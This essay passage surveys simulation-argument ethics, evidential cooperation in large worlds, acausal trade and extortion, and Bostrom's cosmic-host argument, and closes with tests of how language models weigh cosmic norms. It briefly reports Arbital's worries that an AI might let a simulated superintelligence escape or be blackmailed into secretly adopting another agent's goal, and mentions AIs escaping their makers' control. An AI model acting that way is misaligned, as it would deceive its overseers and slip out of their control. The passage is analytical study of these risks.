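If all we know is that we live in one of these worlds, the odds that it is simulated are 10,100 to 1. If we then learn that our world contains simulations, the odds fall to 100 to 1. But if simulators always ended a simulation before its inhabitants could run their own, only the unsimulated world would contain simulations, so running one would prove that we were not simulated.

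In practice, finding simulations would also change our estimate of how many exist, so Thomas thinks the overall effect is hard to judge. The objection does not help Margaret, because every simulated Margaret who finishes the program faces the same decision as the original. Humanity is in her position only if simulations of our history commonly continue until their inhabitants are ready to run their own.

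### Whether simulators might want us to find out

Saad cites the philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Latham among those who reject Greene's warning about tests. They begin with the simulators' interests. If simulations are common enough for us to be in one, simulated civilisations probably run simulations of their own, creating several levels. Suppose there are three levels, including the unsimulated world, and we are equally likely to be on either of the simulated ones. The chance that our simulators are unsimulated is then 50%, and it falls with more levels. Counting worlds instead of levels can make it much lower. In Thomas's example, only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds, about 1%, have unsimulated simulators.

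Simulators who suspected that they were in a simulation would want to know what happens to a civilisation that discovers it is in one. They might even end a simulation if it seemed that its inhabitants would never find out. The computing power needed for nested simulations limits this argument, since Bostrom expects simulators to stop most simulated civilisations from running their own. But even unsimulated simulators could not be certain that they were unsimulated, so they might be curious too.

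Braddon-Mitchell and Latham then argue that Greene's conclusion does not follow even if the simulators care only about unsimulated worlds. Finding out that we are simulated might change little. We would still have trees and hands, and still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change. Many religious people already believe that somebody made the world, yet they hold jobs and make plans. Some physicists might change their research topics, but the work of a historian studying the causes of a war would hardly change.

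Even if our discovery had large effects, simulators could still learn from them what would happen if a world like their own wrongly concluded that it was simulated. A faulty experiment could lead an unsimulated civilisation to that conclusion, and its members would behave much as we would after a correct experiment. A test might also crash the program or change its laws, but Braddon-Mitchell and Latham see no reason to think it more likely to do so than any other unusual event.

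Finally, they argue that a rule of avoiding every imaginable catastrophe would give no guidance on whether to test. The simulators might dislike being discovered, but they might also be waiting for it, so the rule would give us a reason both to test and not to test.

### What would tip the balance

The two dangers cancel only if they are equally likely. Let s be the probability that we live in a simulation, and d the probability that a test reveals this if we do. Let x be the probability that the simulators would end our world because of the discovery, and y the probability that they would end it because no discovery had come. The test then changes the risk of termination by

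s × d × (x − y)

With invented values of 10% for s, 1% for d, 2% for x and 1% for y, the test adds a risk of one in 100,000, or 0.001%. Greene thinks it would have taken extreme rewards to justify a risk of that size at the collider. If x is 1% and y is 2%, the test reduces the risk by the same amount.

We have a reason to delay testing whether we live in a simulation. We could still run the test later, and simulators who want us to make the discovery can wait for it, but we could do nothing once they had ended our world. This reason would disappear if we learned that they were about to lose patience.

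The simulators' ability to fake results reduces the danger of testing. Simulators who would be most upset by a discovery have the strongest reason to prevent it, so successful tests should happen mainly in simulations whose owners allow them. This makes both d and x smaller. The exception is careless simulators, who might fail to prevent the discovery and then find that it had ruined their work.

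Our survival so far is weak evidence that simulators would tolerate our suspicion. Turchin and colleagues note that people had discussed simulations openly for about 20 years without the world ending, which suggests that any simulators tolerate it. But even if most simulators ended such worlds, the survivors would all observe what we do, because nobody would be left in the other worlds to notice. Those 20 years also involved only speculation, since nobody has yet found convincing evidence of a simulation.

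### Hanson's advice on living in a simulation

Hanson asked how people should behave if they think they might be in a simulation but know nothing specific about it. One example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated for one night for the benefit of a guest from the future. If the guest walks out into the street, the program may delete the other partygoers and create pedestrians. A partygoer who knew this would try to keep the guest entertained and would not save for retirement.

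Hanson concludes from such cases that, all else being equal, people should live more for today, be entertaining, take part in pivotal events and keep the famous people around them interested. He also concludes that they should care less about others, some of whom may be simple programs with no inner life. How much weight this advice deserves depends on how likely a simulation is.

Hanson also suggested that simulators might end a world in which too many people were confident they were in a simulation. But the simulators' own history probably included many people who thought this likely, so a world with too few believers might also look wrong to them. On this view, it is safest if as many people speak openly about simulators as would have done so in an unsimulated world. Mark Walker, in an e-mail exchange with Hanson (2001), replied that everything depends on the experimenters' motives, and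 that if they want to study people who are unaware of the simulation, we should act as if we are not in one.

How we should behave would depend on the simulators' motives. Drama might please simulators who were watching for fun but spoil a study of ordinary life. Bostrom considers Hanson's points weak and thinks other considerations partly outweigh them. He recommends doing roughly what we should do anyway, such as brushing our teeth and being kind. Caring less about other people would be an especially bad gamble, since they may be as conscious as we are.

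### Pleading and bargaining with simulators

In a 2001 e-mail to Hanson, Hal Finney suggested that prayer might be more likely to work in a simulation, because simulators descended from humans might share enough of our psychology to answer an appeal for help. Hanson replied that statistics on whether prayer works might be misleading, since the simulators might simulate only our immediate surroundings and make up the figures for everywhere else.

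Pleading with simulators depends on much more than the simulation argument shows. The simulators must exist, pay attention to what individuals say, be open to persuasion and be willing to set aside whatever purpose has kept them from intervening. Each condition makes it less likely that pleading would work, as in the five-premise argument about watchers in general. James_Miller and avturchin hope that contact with aliens might persuade simulators to keep our world running, which requires a similar guess about what simulators find worth watching.

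The suffering in our world is evidence against kind simulators, as it is against other kind watchers. Saad thinks that the moral problems of our world, combined with the simulation argument, support the idea of a morally flawed or indifferent creator. A kind simulator might still have a reason not to intervene, but that reason would probably also lead it to refuse our request.

Bargaining is harder still because we have almost nothing to withhold. The simulators can read our thoughts, copy us and rerun our history with different starting conditions, so they can find out what we would do in return for a favour without granting it.

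The most plausible exception is a simulator that runs our world to predict how other powerful agents will behave, so that it can trade with them. A commenter on the forum post *are we so good to simulate* guessed that simulations for science or for this kind of trade make up more than one part in 100,000 of everything that exists, weighted by how much each part counts, but called the figure "very unconfident". Even this simulator would be trading with the agents it wanted to predict rather than with us. It would want to see what we do when we are unsure whether anyone is watching, and answering our messages could spoil the prediction.

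## Reasons to act that come from agents we can never contact

A simulator or a nearby probe could notice a message, but some agents may be so far away that the expansion of space prevents any signal from reaching them. Some decision theorists argue that these agents still give us reasons to act. Our choices may be evidence about theirs, and they may be able to work out what we would do without observing us.

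Several theories in physics imply that agents we can never contact exist. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) lists an infinite universe, a universe that endlessly expands and collapses, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted the many-worlds interpretation in informal polls. If any of these theories is right, there could be a vast number of intelligent beings elsewhere even if we are alone in our galaxy.

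### The donation game

Suppose that two players each decide whether to help the other, without communicating. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other player b. If b is 5 and c is 1, my payoffs are:

| | The other player helps | The other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| I help | 4 | −1 |
| I refuse | 5 | 0 |

We both do better if we both help than if we both refuse, but whatever the other player does, I do better by refusing.

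Let p be the chance that the other player helps if I help, and q the chance that the other player helps if I refuse. Under evidential decision theory, the two choices are worth

helping: p × b − c

refusing: q × b

Helping is therefore better when

(p − q) × b > c

With b = 5 and c = 1, I should help only if p exceeds q by more than 0.2. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, helping is worth 2 and refusing is worth 1.5, so I should help. If q is 0.5, refusing is worth 2.5 and I should refuse. If p and q are both 0.95, I should refuse even though my partner is likely to help, because my choice is no evidence of what the partner will do.

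Causal decision theorists object that my choice cannot change the other player's. They therefore assign the same probability, r, to the other player helping whatever I do. Helping is then worth r × b − c and refusing is worth r × b, so helping is always worse by c and a self-interested player should never do it. Someone who values the other player's welfare even a quarter as much as their own would still give up 1 so that the other player gains 5.

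### The best case for each theory

Evidential decision theory looks strongest when the agents are copies of one another. Oesterheld adapts a 20-player game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Each player can add either $2 to everyone else's winnings or $5 to their own. If all 20 cooperate, each gets $38, and if all 20 take the $5, each gets $5. Suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of me in identical surroundings, and our brains work deterministically. I cannot take the $5 while my copies cooperate, so I will end up with either $38 or $5, and a theory on which I should take the $5 looks wrong.

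Even a causal decision theorist, if warned the day before being copied, would want to commit firmly to cooperating, since that commitment would cause all the copies to cooperate. But this reasoning does not extend to beings that already exist elsewhere, because our commitments cannot affect them.

Causal decision theorists can reply with another of Oesterheld's examples. A postal worker who predicts the players' answers almost perfectly tells me that 18 of the other 19 will take the $5. My own choice then gives me almost no further evidence about theirs, so I should take the $5 even under evidential decision theory. The same would be true if the postal worker had told me that everyone else was cooperating. Causal decision theorists can therefore ask why I should cooperate before hearing the news, if I would want to take the money whatever the news was. Oesterheld answers that the news is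 harmful because everyone who hears it stops cooperating, and that I should instead do what I would have committed to before hearing it. Decision theorists call this updatelessness, and it sometimes means turning down a guaranteed $5.

Correlations can also mislead. Suppose that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than others do, but only because one gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to forbid it. Oesterheld replies that people who give up gum after studying these figures learn little about their genes, because the gene presumably influences chewing through taste, not through how people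 respond to statistics.

This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case for helping distant agents. If I help because of an unusual philosophical argument, my choice is evidence only about agents who have taken the same argument seriously.

No experiment can settle the dispute. If I cooperate with my copies and collect $38, a causal decision theorist will say I could have had $43. The standard puzzle that divides the two theories is Newcomb's problem. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers favoured the causal answer to it and about 20% favoured the other. Decision theorists were especially likely to favour the causal answer. Some philosophers argue that anyone in doubt should follow evidential decision theory because much more is at stake if it is right, but this argument has some of the same problems as Pascal's wager.

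### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld applies the donation game to the whole universe, an idea that its supporters now call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). We cannot send distant agents anything, so we can help them only by doing things here that they would want. Suppose I care only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains in my region. I could reduce it by one more unit, or I could create a society of happy people who make art and study science, which would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. One of those agents may live in a fascinating world full of wars and pain that she could relieve while giving up little of what she values. If she reasons as I do, my decision to serve her values is evidence that she will serve mine.

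This works only for agents who care about what happens far away. A person who cares only about their own life on Earth gains nothing when someone relieves suffering in another universe.

The agents we help need not be the ones who help us. Suppose that n agents all reach the same decision. Each can either produce u for its own values or produce v for each of k others chosen at random. If everyone helps, each agent has a chance of k/n of receiving help from any particular helper, and there are n helpers, so it can expect

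n × (k / n) × v = k × v

Helping is better when k × v exceeds u. The number of agents cancels out, and no agent needs to know who the others are or check what they did.

It is unrealistic to expect all these agents to decide alike, but Oesterheld argues that weak correlations are enough. If my cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, I can expect 10 million more of them to do so. However, some of those agents will share my values, and when they help others, my values lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million distant agents share my values and a million have different ones. Each can give up 1 unit for its own values to produce 5 for the other group's. If I help, the chance that each agent with my values helps rises by 2 percentage points, and the chance for each of the others rises by 0.5 points:

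loss to my values: 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 20,000

gain to my values: 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 5 = 25,000

I should therefore help, and the 1 unit I lose directly hardly matters. If the second figure were 0.1 points, the gain would be only 5,000, so I should refuse.

The threshold is still 0.2, but it now applies to a ratio. My choice has to be more than a fifth as informative about agents with other values as it is about agents who share mine. This condition may be hard to meet, because agents who share my values probably resemble me in other ways too.

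Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, derives a general condition of this kind, which weights gains and losses by how common one believes each type of agent is. An agent that is certain everyone else shares its values has nobody to trade with. In one example, the gains from cooperation are roughly proportional to the square of the probability each type assigns to meeting the other, so halving that probability cuts the gains to about a quarter. Treutlein also proves that if the agents' choices are independent, the only equilibria are the ordinary ones of game theory. In the main model, each agent then pursues its own values, as causal decision theory recommends.

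Our cooperation could in principle make some agents less likely to cooperate, but this cannot be true of all of them. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Oesterheld shows that in a large group the average correlation can be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

The practical advice is mild, partly because nobody knows what distant agents want. Oesterheld recommends promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our more intelligent descendants take up the idea, because they would be better at working out how to help. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, tentatively estimates that ECL with evolved aliens should make us care 1.5 to 10 times as much about helping distant civilisations. Finnveden does not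 estimate how much we should have cared to begin with, so the result could still be small. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research on ECL, but according to its *Overview*, the subject is not currently a priority.

### Acausal trade

Two agents who do not resemble each other might still cooperate if they could predict each other. In acausal trade, each agent helps only if it predicts that the other would help in return, and neither needs to receive a signal. Oesterheld treats ECL as a special case in which resemblance does the work of prediction. The two differ in what they require:

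| | ECL | Acausal trade |
|---|---|---|
| What links the two choices | The agents reason alike | Each agent predicts the other |
| Whether each agent's help depends on a prediction about its partner | No | Yes |
| Who helps me | Any agent that reasons as I do | The partner that I help |
| What I need to know | That such agents probably exist | My partner's policy, in some detail |

Mutual prediction seems to lead to an infinite regress, since I have to predict an agent that is predicting me. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed how computer programs that can read each other's code may avoid it. Consider a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, the argument runs as follows:

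1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of S, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes S true.
3. The programs can prove step 2 for themselves.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. Both programs therefore find a proof of S and cooperate.

The programs do not have to be identical, and neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects.

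Predictions do not have to be perfect to give me a reason to help. Suppose that the other agent helps if it predicts that I will, and that its predictions are correct with probability a whatever I choose. Then p is a and q is 1 − a, so in the donation game I should help when

2a − 1 > 0.2

An accuracy of more than 60% is enough. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan describes a tournament for short JavaScript programs and suggests that even crude checks of an opponent's text can be better than nothing when a program cannot do much computation on it.

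Humans cannot inspect a distant agent, so to trade with one they would need good reason to believe that it exists, predicts them and will help them only if they help it. As with Pascal's wager, imagining such an agent is not enough. Oesterheld notes that people usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AI systems.

A distant agent might also decide that humans would be poor partners. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) argues that it would be foolish to cooperate with causal decision theorists, because they would not cooperate in return. If philosophers are representative, a large share of humanity may be causal decision theorists.

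### Critch's case for shared norms

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, thinks that discussions of acausal trade focus too much on bargains between pairs of civilisations. He calls his alternative "acausal normalcy". In the usual account, one civilisation simulates a second, which is simulating the first, and so on until they reach a deal. Critch points out that writing out an argument about what the other side would accept takes much less computation. A civilisation could also do better by producing something many others value than by looking for partners one at a time, because all of them would then have a reason to reward it. Civilisations that reason about one another could also agree on norms, including a norm against making certain trades.

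Each civilisation would find these norms by asking which norms beings who were all asking the same question would agree to. Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this. The question is circular, but he argues that a civilisation can answer it in a few steps of logic, much as the two programs do.

A shared norm should concern something that very different minds would notice and expect others to notice. Critch suggests respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Many strangers might think of a rule about asking before entering someone's home, but few would think of one about copying this season's fashions. The norm would require aliens to get some form of consent from us before visiting Earth. Bostrom makes a related argument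 about the norms of a cosmic host.

Critch's norm would be a non-interference policy that nobody had to teach or enforce, so it could explain why all the civilisations in a crowded galaxy leave us alone, as the zoo hypothesis requires. But the norm would have to be extremely compelling for a thousand civilisations to follow it, and Critch does not think it is. He notes that humans often treat one another badly despite such norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically.

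The norm also fits the zoo hypothesis imperfectly. A rule against entering without consent would still allow a civilisation to ask for consent, so it does not explain why none has contacted us to ask. A hidden probe in the Solar System would arguably break the rule already. But a civilisation that followed the norm would care whether we had consented, so an invitation from Earth would serve a clear purpose.

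### Doubts about resemblance and boundaries

All this assumes that distant beings reason somewhat like we do. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* answers part of the worry that they may not.

The agents need only use the same procedure to make the decision in question, even if their minds otherwise differ.

Even that may be too much to expect. When Hofstadter tried his game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated, one of the six because of a coin toss. These people had a lot in common and still reached opposite answers, so it is hard to be confident about beings from another planet. A weak correlation could be enough in a large world, but only if it is not much weaker for agents with unfamiliar values than for agents who share ours.

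Distant beings might also reason like us and arrive at norms we could never guess. One critic of Critch imagines that most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to us. The critic also suggests that our treatment of animals may already have marked us as uncooperative, so that others feel free to treat us the same way.

Another objection is that boundaries reflect only a balance of power. States respect borders that somebody can defend, but people seldom respect beavers' territory when they drain a wetland. If this is right, a superintelligence would respect our boundaries only while we could make trouble for it. Critch could answer that even a very powerful civilisation may one day meet a stronger one, and so has a reason to support a norm that would protect it. But agents who can never reach each other do not need protection from each other, so they would support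 the norm only if they cared how beings elsewhere were treated or expected to meet other civilisations closer to them.

Civilisations might also combine their values. Treutlein shows that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to reach an outcome where none of them can gain without another losing. They would then respect a boundary only when doing so increased the sum, and our wish to be left alone could be outweighed by other preferences. Critch replies that merging values with a stranger is risky, because the stranger may have exaggerated its preferences to gain a larger share. He thinks civilisations would therefore need rules about boundaries before they could agree on how to merge.

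### Threats from distant agents

If distant agents could reward us for reasoning about them, they might also be able to threaten us. For example, an agent might decide to create suffering minds in its own region unless beings like us served its goals, and rely on us to work this out for ourselves. This idea is known as acausal extortion, and some people who have read about it have become seriously afraid that thinking about such an agent puts them at risk.

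For the threat to work on a human, the person would have to model a particular agent well enough to know what it demanded and whether it was bluffing. The agent would have to know that the person had understood the threat and might give in. It would also have to be willing to spend resources carrying out the threat, even though the victim could never check whether it had. Humans cannot model a superintelligence in nearly this much detail. A frightened person imagines a rough character of their own invention, which gives no real agent any power over them.

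Critch believes that careful reasoning rules out any serious danger of this kind, and that the fear comes mostly from dwelling on the worst possible trades. A shorter argument, based on causal decision theory, is that giving in cannot affect what a distant agent does. This argument is weaker for people who think they may be simulations on that agent's computer.

The danger could be greater for a mind that was able to model a superintelligence accurately. Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, warns against letting an AI model distant superintelligences unless its designers are extremely confident in its values and robustness. It lists four dangers:

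- The AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence, which could then find a way to escape from the simulation.
- The AI might conclude that it was probably in a simulation itself, and that its real surroundings were whatever the simulator wanted them to be.
- The AI might give in to blackmail. It could predict that an agent that wanted only paperclips would do something terrible unless the AI secretly adopted the same goal.
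- The AI might model aliens in enough detail to make them sentient, and harm them in the process.

Arbital suggests designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all, but acknowledges that such an AI would naturally consider them when thinking about the Fermi paradox. AI models already consider aliens in this context, as Claude's analysis of the paradox shows, though comparing explanations for the silence is very different from simulating a superintelligence. In a comment on Arbital's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he found the worry about simulated superintelligences "really unconcerning". He thought that raising such a strange-sounding problem without much stronger grounds would make it harder to get people to listen to real ones.

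### Refusing to give in

The usual defence against extortion is a policy of ignoring threats. Suppose that a successful threat is worth G to the agent that makes it, that carrying out a threat after a refusal costs the agent K, and that the target gives in with probability y. Making the threat pays when

y × G > (1 − y) × K

If the target is certain to refuse, y is zero and an agent can only lose by threatening it. An agent that predicts the refusal therefore has no incentive to make the threat.

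But the refusal has to be very reliable. If G is nine times K, the threat is worth making whenever the target is more than 10% likely to give in. An agent that cannot tell individuals apart will also judge each person by the average, so if enough similar people would give in, it may threaten someone who never would. Evidential decision theory adds a reason to refuse in this case, since one person's refusal is evidence that similar people will refuse too.

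The policy does not deter an agent that enjoys causing harm or predicts its targets badly. A more calculating agent might commit to carrying out its threats whatever its targets do, hoping they will foresee this and give in. The targets would then wish they had committed to refusing even earlier. In such a commitment race, each side has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. If both commit, the agent carries out its threats and nobody gains.

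It can also be hard to tell a threat from an offer. An agent that withholds help unless we cooperate is making an offer if it would otherwise have ignored us, but something closer to a threat if it would otherwise have helped. Treutlein shows that when agents bargain from a starting point that reflects what they could threaten, the result can be worse than if they had never cooperated. Nobody makes explicit threats in ECL, but Treutlein thinks threats might still matter, and leaves open which starting point to use. A person who refused every conditional proposal would give up acausal trade along with extortion, but could still take part in ECL, because nobody there makes their help conditional on a prediction about anyone else.

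## Bostrom's argument for respecting the norms of a cosmic host

Evidential cooperation treats distant agents as partners whose help we might earn. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that some of them may also have a kind of authority. The cosmic host may have norms that apply to everyone, and newcomers such as humans and their machines may have reason to respect them. He first proposed this in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a draft about the nature of morality. The 2024 draft applies the idea to AI in a series of bullet points, which amount to eight steps:

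1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. It may not directly control every region, and ours may be one of the exceptions.
3. It may still care what happens in such regions.
4. It may be able to influence them indirectly.
5. Its members may share norms.
6. If they do, we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
7. We therefore have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, meaning one that respects the norms and cooperates with the host.
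8. The host may want us to build such a superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make it less likely that we ever will.

In a March 2026 essay, ukc10014, a doctoral student at Goldsmiths, University of London, identified five assumptions behind the argument. Advanced minds must be rational in some recognisable sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate on a very large scale, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must bind us morally or at least give us prudential reasons to respect them. Finally, a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. Each assumption depends on the ones before it, so if one fails, the later ones fail too.

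### Whether a host exists

The first step is the easiest to accept because a host could exist in several ways. If we live in a simulation, somebody runs it. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories of physics add other universes, and some religions add a god. Humans might also create a superintelligence that later becomes part of a host. If each of these five possibilities had an independent 30% chance of being true, an invented figure, the chance that at least one was true would be

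1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 83%

But these hosts have little in common. A simulator could change our world tomorrow, a civilisation beyond the reach of light never could, and one that we create does not exist yet. The later steps require a suitable kind of host, and the high probability of the first step does not show that such a host is likely to exist.

The possibilities can also support one another. Bostrom imagines a quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator will arise. Suppose the simulator would create 1,000 simulated histories like ours in addition to the original one. If the coin lands only one way, the chance that we live in a simulation is about 50%. On the many-worlds interpretation, it lands both ways, in different branches. If each branch has a weight of ½, the simulated histories have a total weight of 500 and the original ones a total weight of 1, so we almost certainly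 live in a simulation. The 50% figure assumes that our existence is not evidence for the outcome with more observers, which is disputed.

*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a sympathetic response that connects the host with belief in God, calls it incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. This claim is too strong, because someone who thinks intelligence hardly ever evolves could consistently expect our descendants to be the first superintelligence in the observable universe. As ukc10014 points out, if no norms exist yet, the question becomes whether humans should try to start some.

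### Influence without control

A host might lack control over our region because it cannot reach it, or because it has a reason to hold back, as a simulator or a god might. It could still want things to go well here for our sake. One member of the host might also want us to behave in a certain way because a second member predicts our behaviour and adjusts its treatment of the first accordingly.

The host would influence us indirectly, through what it does in the places it controls. Suppose that humans care about the suffering of animals everywhere, and that a distant civilisation treats its own animals better if it predicts that beings like us will respect its norms. Anyone here who worked this out would have a reason to respect those norms, which makes this a form of acausal trade.

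Actors outside the host's control may also come under it later, for instance by meeting an advanced civilisation or by building a superintelligence that joins the host. Bostrom's earlier draft compares our position to that of a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior manager. Even if the senior manager can never deal with the worker directly, the worker should pay attention to what the senior manager wants, because it affects how the junior manager will react. The junior manager is more like a future superintelligence that has learned the host's wishes than like any institution on Earth today, since no government or employer has, as far as anyone knows, heard from the host.

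### How the members might come to share norms

Bostrom allows that the members of a host might be in conflict, ignore one another or act as one. He gives two main reasons why they might agree. First, they might become alike. Wise beings may tend towards the same values, or societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves may settle into similar arrangements. Even AI systems that escape their makers' control might mostly share the same goal, though he says we do not understand the mechanisms well enough to know. Second, members who differ might coordinate, either by dealing with each other directly or by predicting each other's choices.

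ukc10014 distinguishes three routes to norms, each with its own obstacle. The first is contact. Neighbouring civilisations could negotiate as human states do, but a message and its reply may take thousands of years, which leaves little room for bargaining. They might also be able to check each other's conduct only where their territories meet. An agreement about how to treat the beings deep inside a territory, as humans might be, would be especially hard to verify.

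The second route is influence. A strong civilisation may find it easier to steer its neighbours than to govern them, much as great powers on Earth have relied on client states. But ukc10014 distinguishes a norm, which persists because several parties expect one another to comply, from domination, in which one party imposes a rule with very little effort. We might have to obey a dominant power, such as a lone simulator, but it would be odd to call its orders the norms of a community.

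The third route is correlation, as in evidential cooperation, which works only if the civilisations reason alike. Evolution gives some reason to doubt this. Octopuses are intelligent and dexterous but have built no technology, and simple rules of thumb can serve an organism better than elaborate reasoning. ukc10014 concludes that aliens might be very well adapted to their surroundings and still lack anything we would recognise as a moral concept.

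Many capable civilisations might also take no part. ukc10014 lists some possibilities:

- Quiet civilisations, which the novelist Stanisław Lem imagined in 1964, stop expanding and merge with their environment.
- Indifferent ones do not care what happens elsewhere.
- Wary ones hide from possible enemies.
- Watchers, as in John Smart's hypothesis, avoid contact in order to preserve diversity.
- Bored ones adapt so completely to their surroundings that intelligence stops being useful and withers.
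- Sleepers shut down for billions of years until the universe is colder and computation is more efficient.

A few breakaway groups could still expand and fill a large region, just as a few defectors could end a shared silence. This makes it more likely that somebody dominates at the largest scale, but it doesn't make whoever dominates more likely to be representative. The civilisations that shaped the norms would be the ones that wanted to shape others' behaviour, and the quiet and sleeping majority, if there is one, might disagree with them. ukc10014 thinks the moral case for obeying the host would then be weaker, though the prudential case might still hold.

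### Prudential and moral reasons to comply

If the host can affect us or things we care about, and its reaction depends on our behaviour, we have a prudential reason to take its preferences into account. Bostrom adds three possible moral reasons.

The first is that cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. This follows from his view in the earlier draft that moral truths depend on a community's norms, slightly corrected for mistakes. Communities can sit inside larger ones, so the norms of the largest would form a "higher morality". One objection is that powerful members have more say in making norms, so the view could reduce to might makes right. Bostrom replies that real communities have developed norms that protect the weak, and that higher morality might require some care for them. But he is only hoping that the host's norms do the same, and anyone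 who rejects his account of morality need not accept that cosmic norms might be part of morality.

The second reason is courtesy. Bostrom gives the examples of a traveller in a sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window open, a guest in a house with strange rules, and an immigrant to a country with some mildly harmful laws. Each may have a moral reason to comply even if nobody could force them to. But the traveller's companions have said what they want, and the guest and the immigrant have come to somebody else's home. Humans evolved here, and nobody has told us the rules. The examples therefore support respecting the host's wishes once we know them, but give less support to guessing at them.

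The third reason is that the host probably knows better. If moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, a species with our odd evolutionary history and troubled past is unlikely to be the best judge of them, and host members would surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge. But we can work out their opinions only through our own thinking. Bostrom suggests imagining how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to one with a different evolutionary origin. This is good advice, but people can follow it without believing in a host.

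Bostrom also warns against too much calculation. The host may judge how we reached a decision as well as what we decided, and a newcomer intent on getting as much as possible might already be behaving badly. He writes, "Game theory may be morally suspect." This warning is in tension with the prudential argument, since anyone who complied purely out of self-interest would be calculating in the way he warns against.

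### A good citizen, and how soon

Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to raising a child to be a good citizen. Parents want the child to respect other people and contribute to the community, but also to have room to pursue its own interests. A good cosmic citizen could likewise use some of its resources as it pleased and have some say in the norms. Bostrom does not think we may choose the voting system ourselves. The host might count one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and it might give more votes to those who arrived first.

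A superintelligence would increase the host's influence here, because it could work out the norms better than we can and would have the power to act on them. Bostrom thinks hosts with very different values would welcome a superintelligence fully aligned with them. Such a superintelligence would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. A merely cooperative one could still be a useful trading partner, and only a quarrelsome one might be unwelcome.

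Bostrom is more tentative about timing. A delay of a century or so matters little on a cosmic scale, but it could lead to our never building superintelligence at all. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and competitors catching up will end the pause. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to stop everyone from running advanced AI models. This pause is more likely to become permanent, because opposition to AI could harden and the agencies enforcing the ban could grow. But he calls it "very unclear" whether a superintelligence built sooner would be better or worse from the host's point of view, and says the host may want us to solve alignment first if the risk of our never building superintelligence stays low.

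Some invented numbers show how much depends on that unclear point. Suppose that without a delay there is a 95% chance that we build a superintelligence and an even chance that it turns out to be a good citizen. A delay lowers the first figure to 90% and raises the second to 60%. Let a good citizen be worth 1 to the host, no superintelligence 0 and a bad citizen x. The two options are worth

no delay: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5x)

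delay: 0.90 × (0.6 + 0.4x)

The host should prefer the delay unless x is above about 0.57, meaning it values a bad citizen more than half as much as a good one. So delay can be better for the host even though it makes superintelligence less likely.

The host's interests could also differ sharply from ours. Bostrom notes that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies, although the expected number is the same. Our goals are fairly easy to satisfy, so an AI that shared them might be a good neighbour. But if most members of the host were AIs that had escaped their makers' control, and nearly all such AIs had the same goal, the host might prefer us to fail at alignment too, in which case its approval would be little comfort to humans.

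Bostrom has since argued on other grounds for developing superintelligence fairly quickly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs the risks and benefits for people alive now and sets aside simulations and "other arcane considerations", so its argument does not depend on a cosmic host.

### Tests on language models

ukc10014 could not test whether a superintelligence would discover cosmic norms, but did test whether current language models would act on them when told to. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes the experiments. They began with a constitution, a document setting out how an AI should behave, whose 37 clauses followed an early one from Anthropic. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to every clause. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's website, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower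 of the Kyoto School of philosophy and an advocate of the cosmic host. A language model then combined the amendments into two constitutions, one assuming a 10% probability that the host and its norms exist and the other assuming 90%.

The models answered 30 moral dilemmas, which other language models had based on science fiction, fantasy and Indigenous myths. Each dilemma offered a choice between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. The models answered first without a constitution and then with one in the prompt. Without one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms in 18% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus models in 3% to 7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in 0% to 11%.

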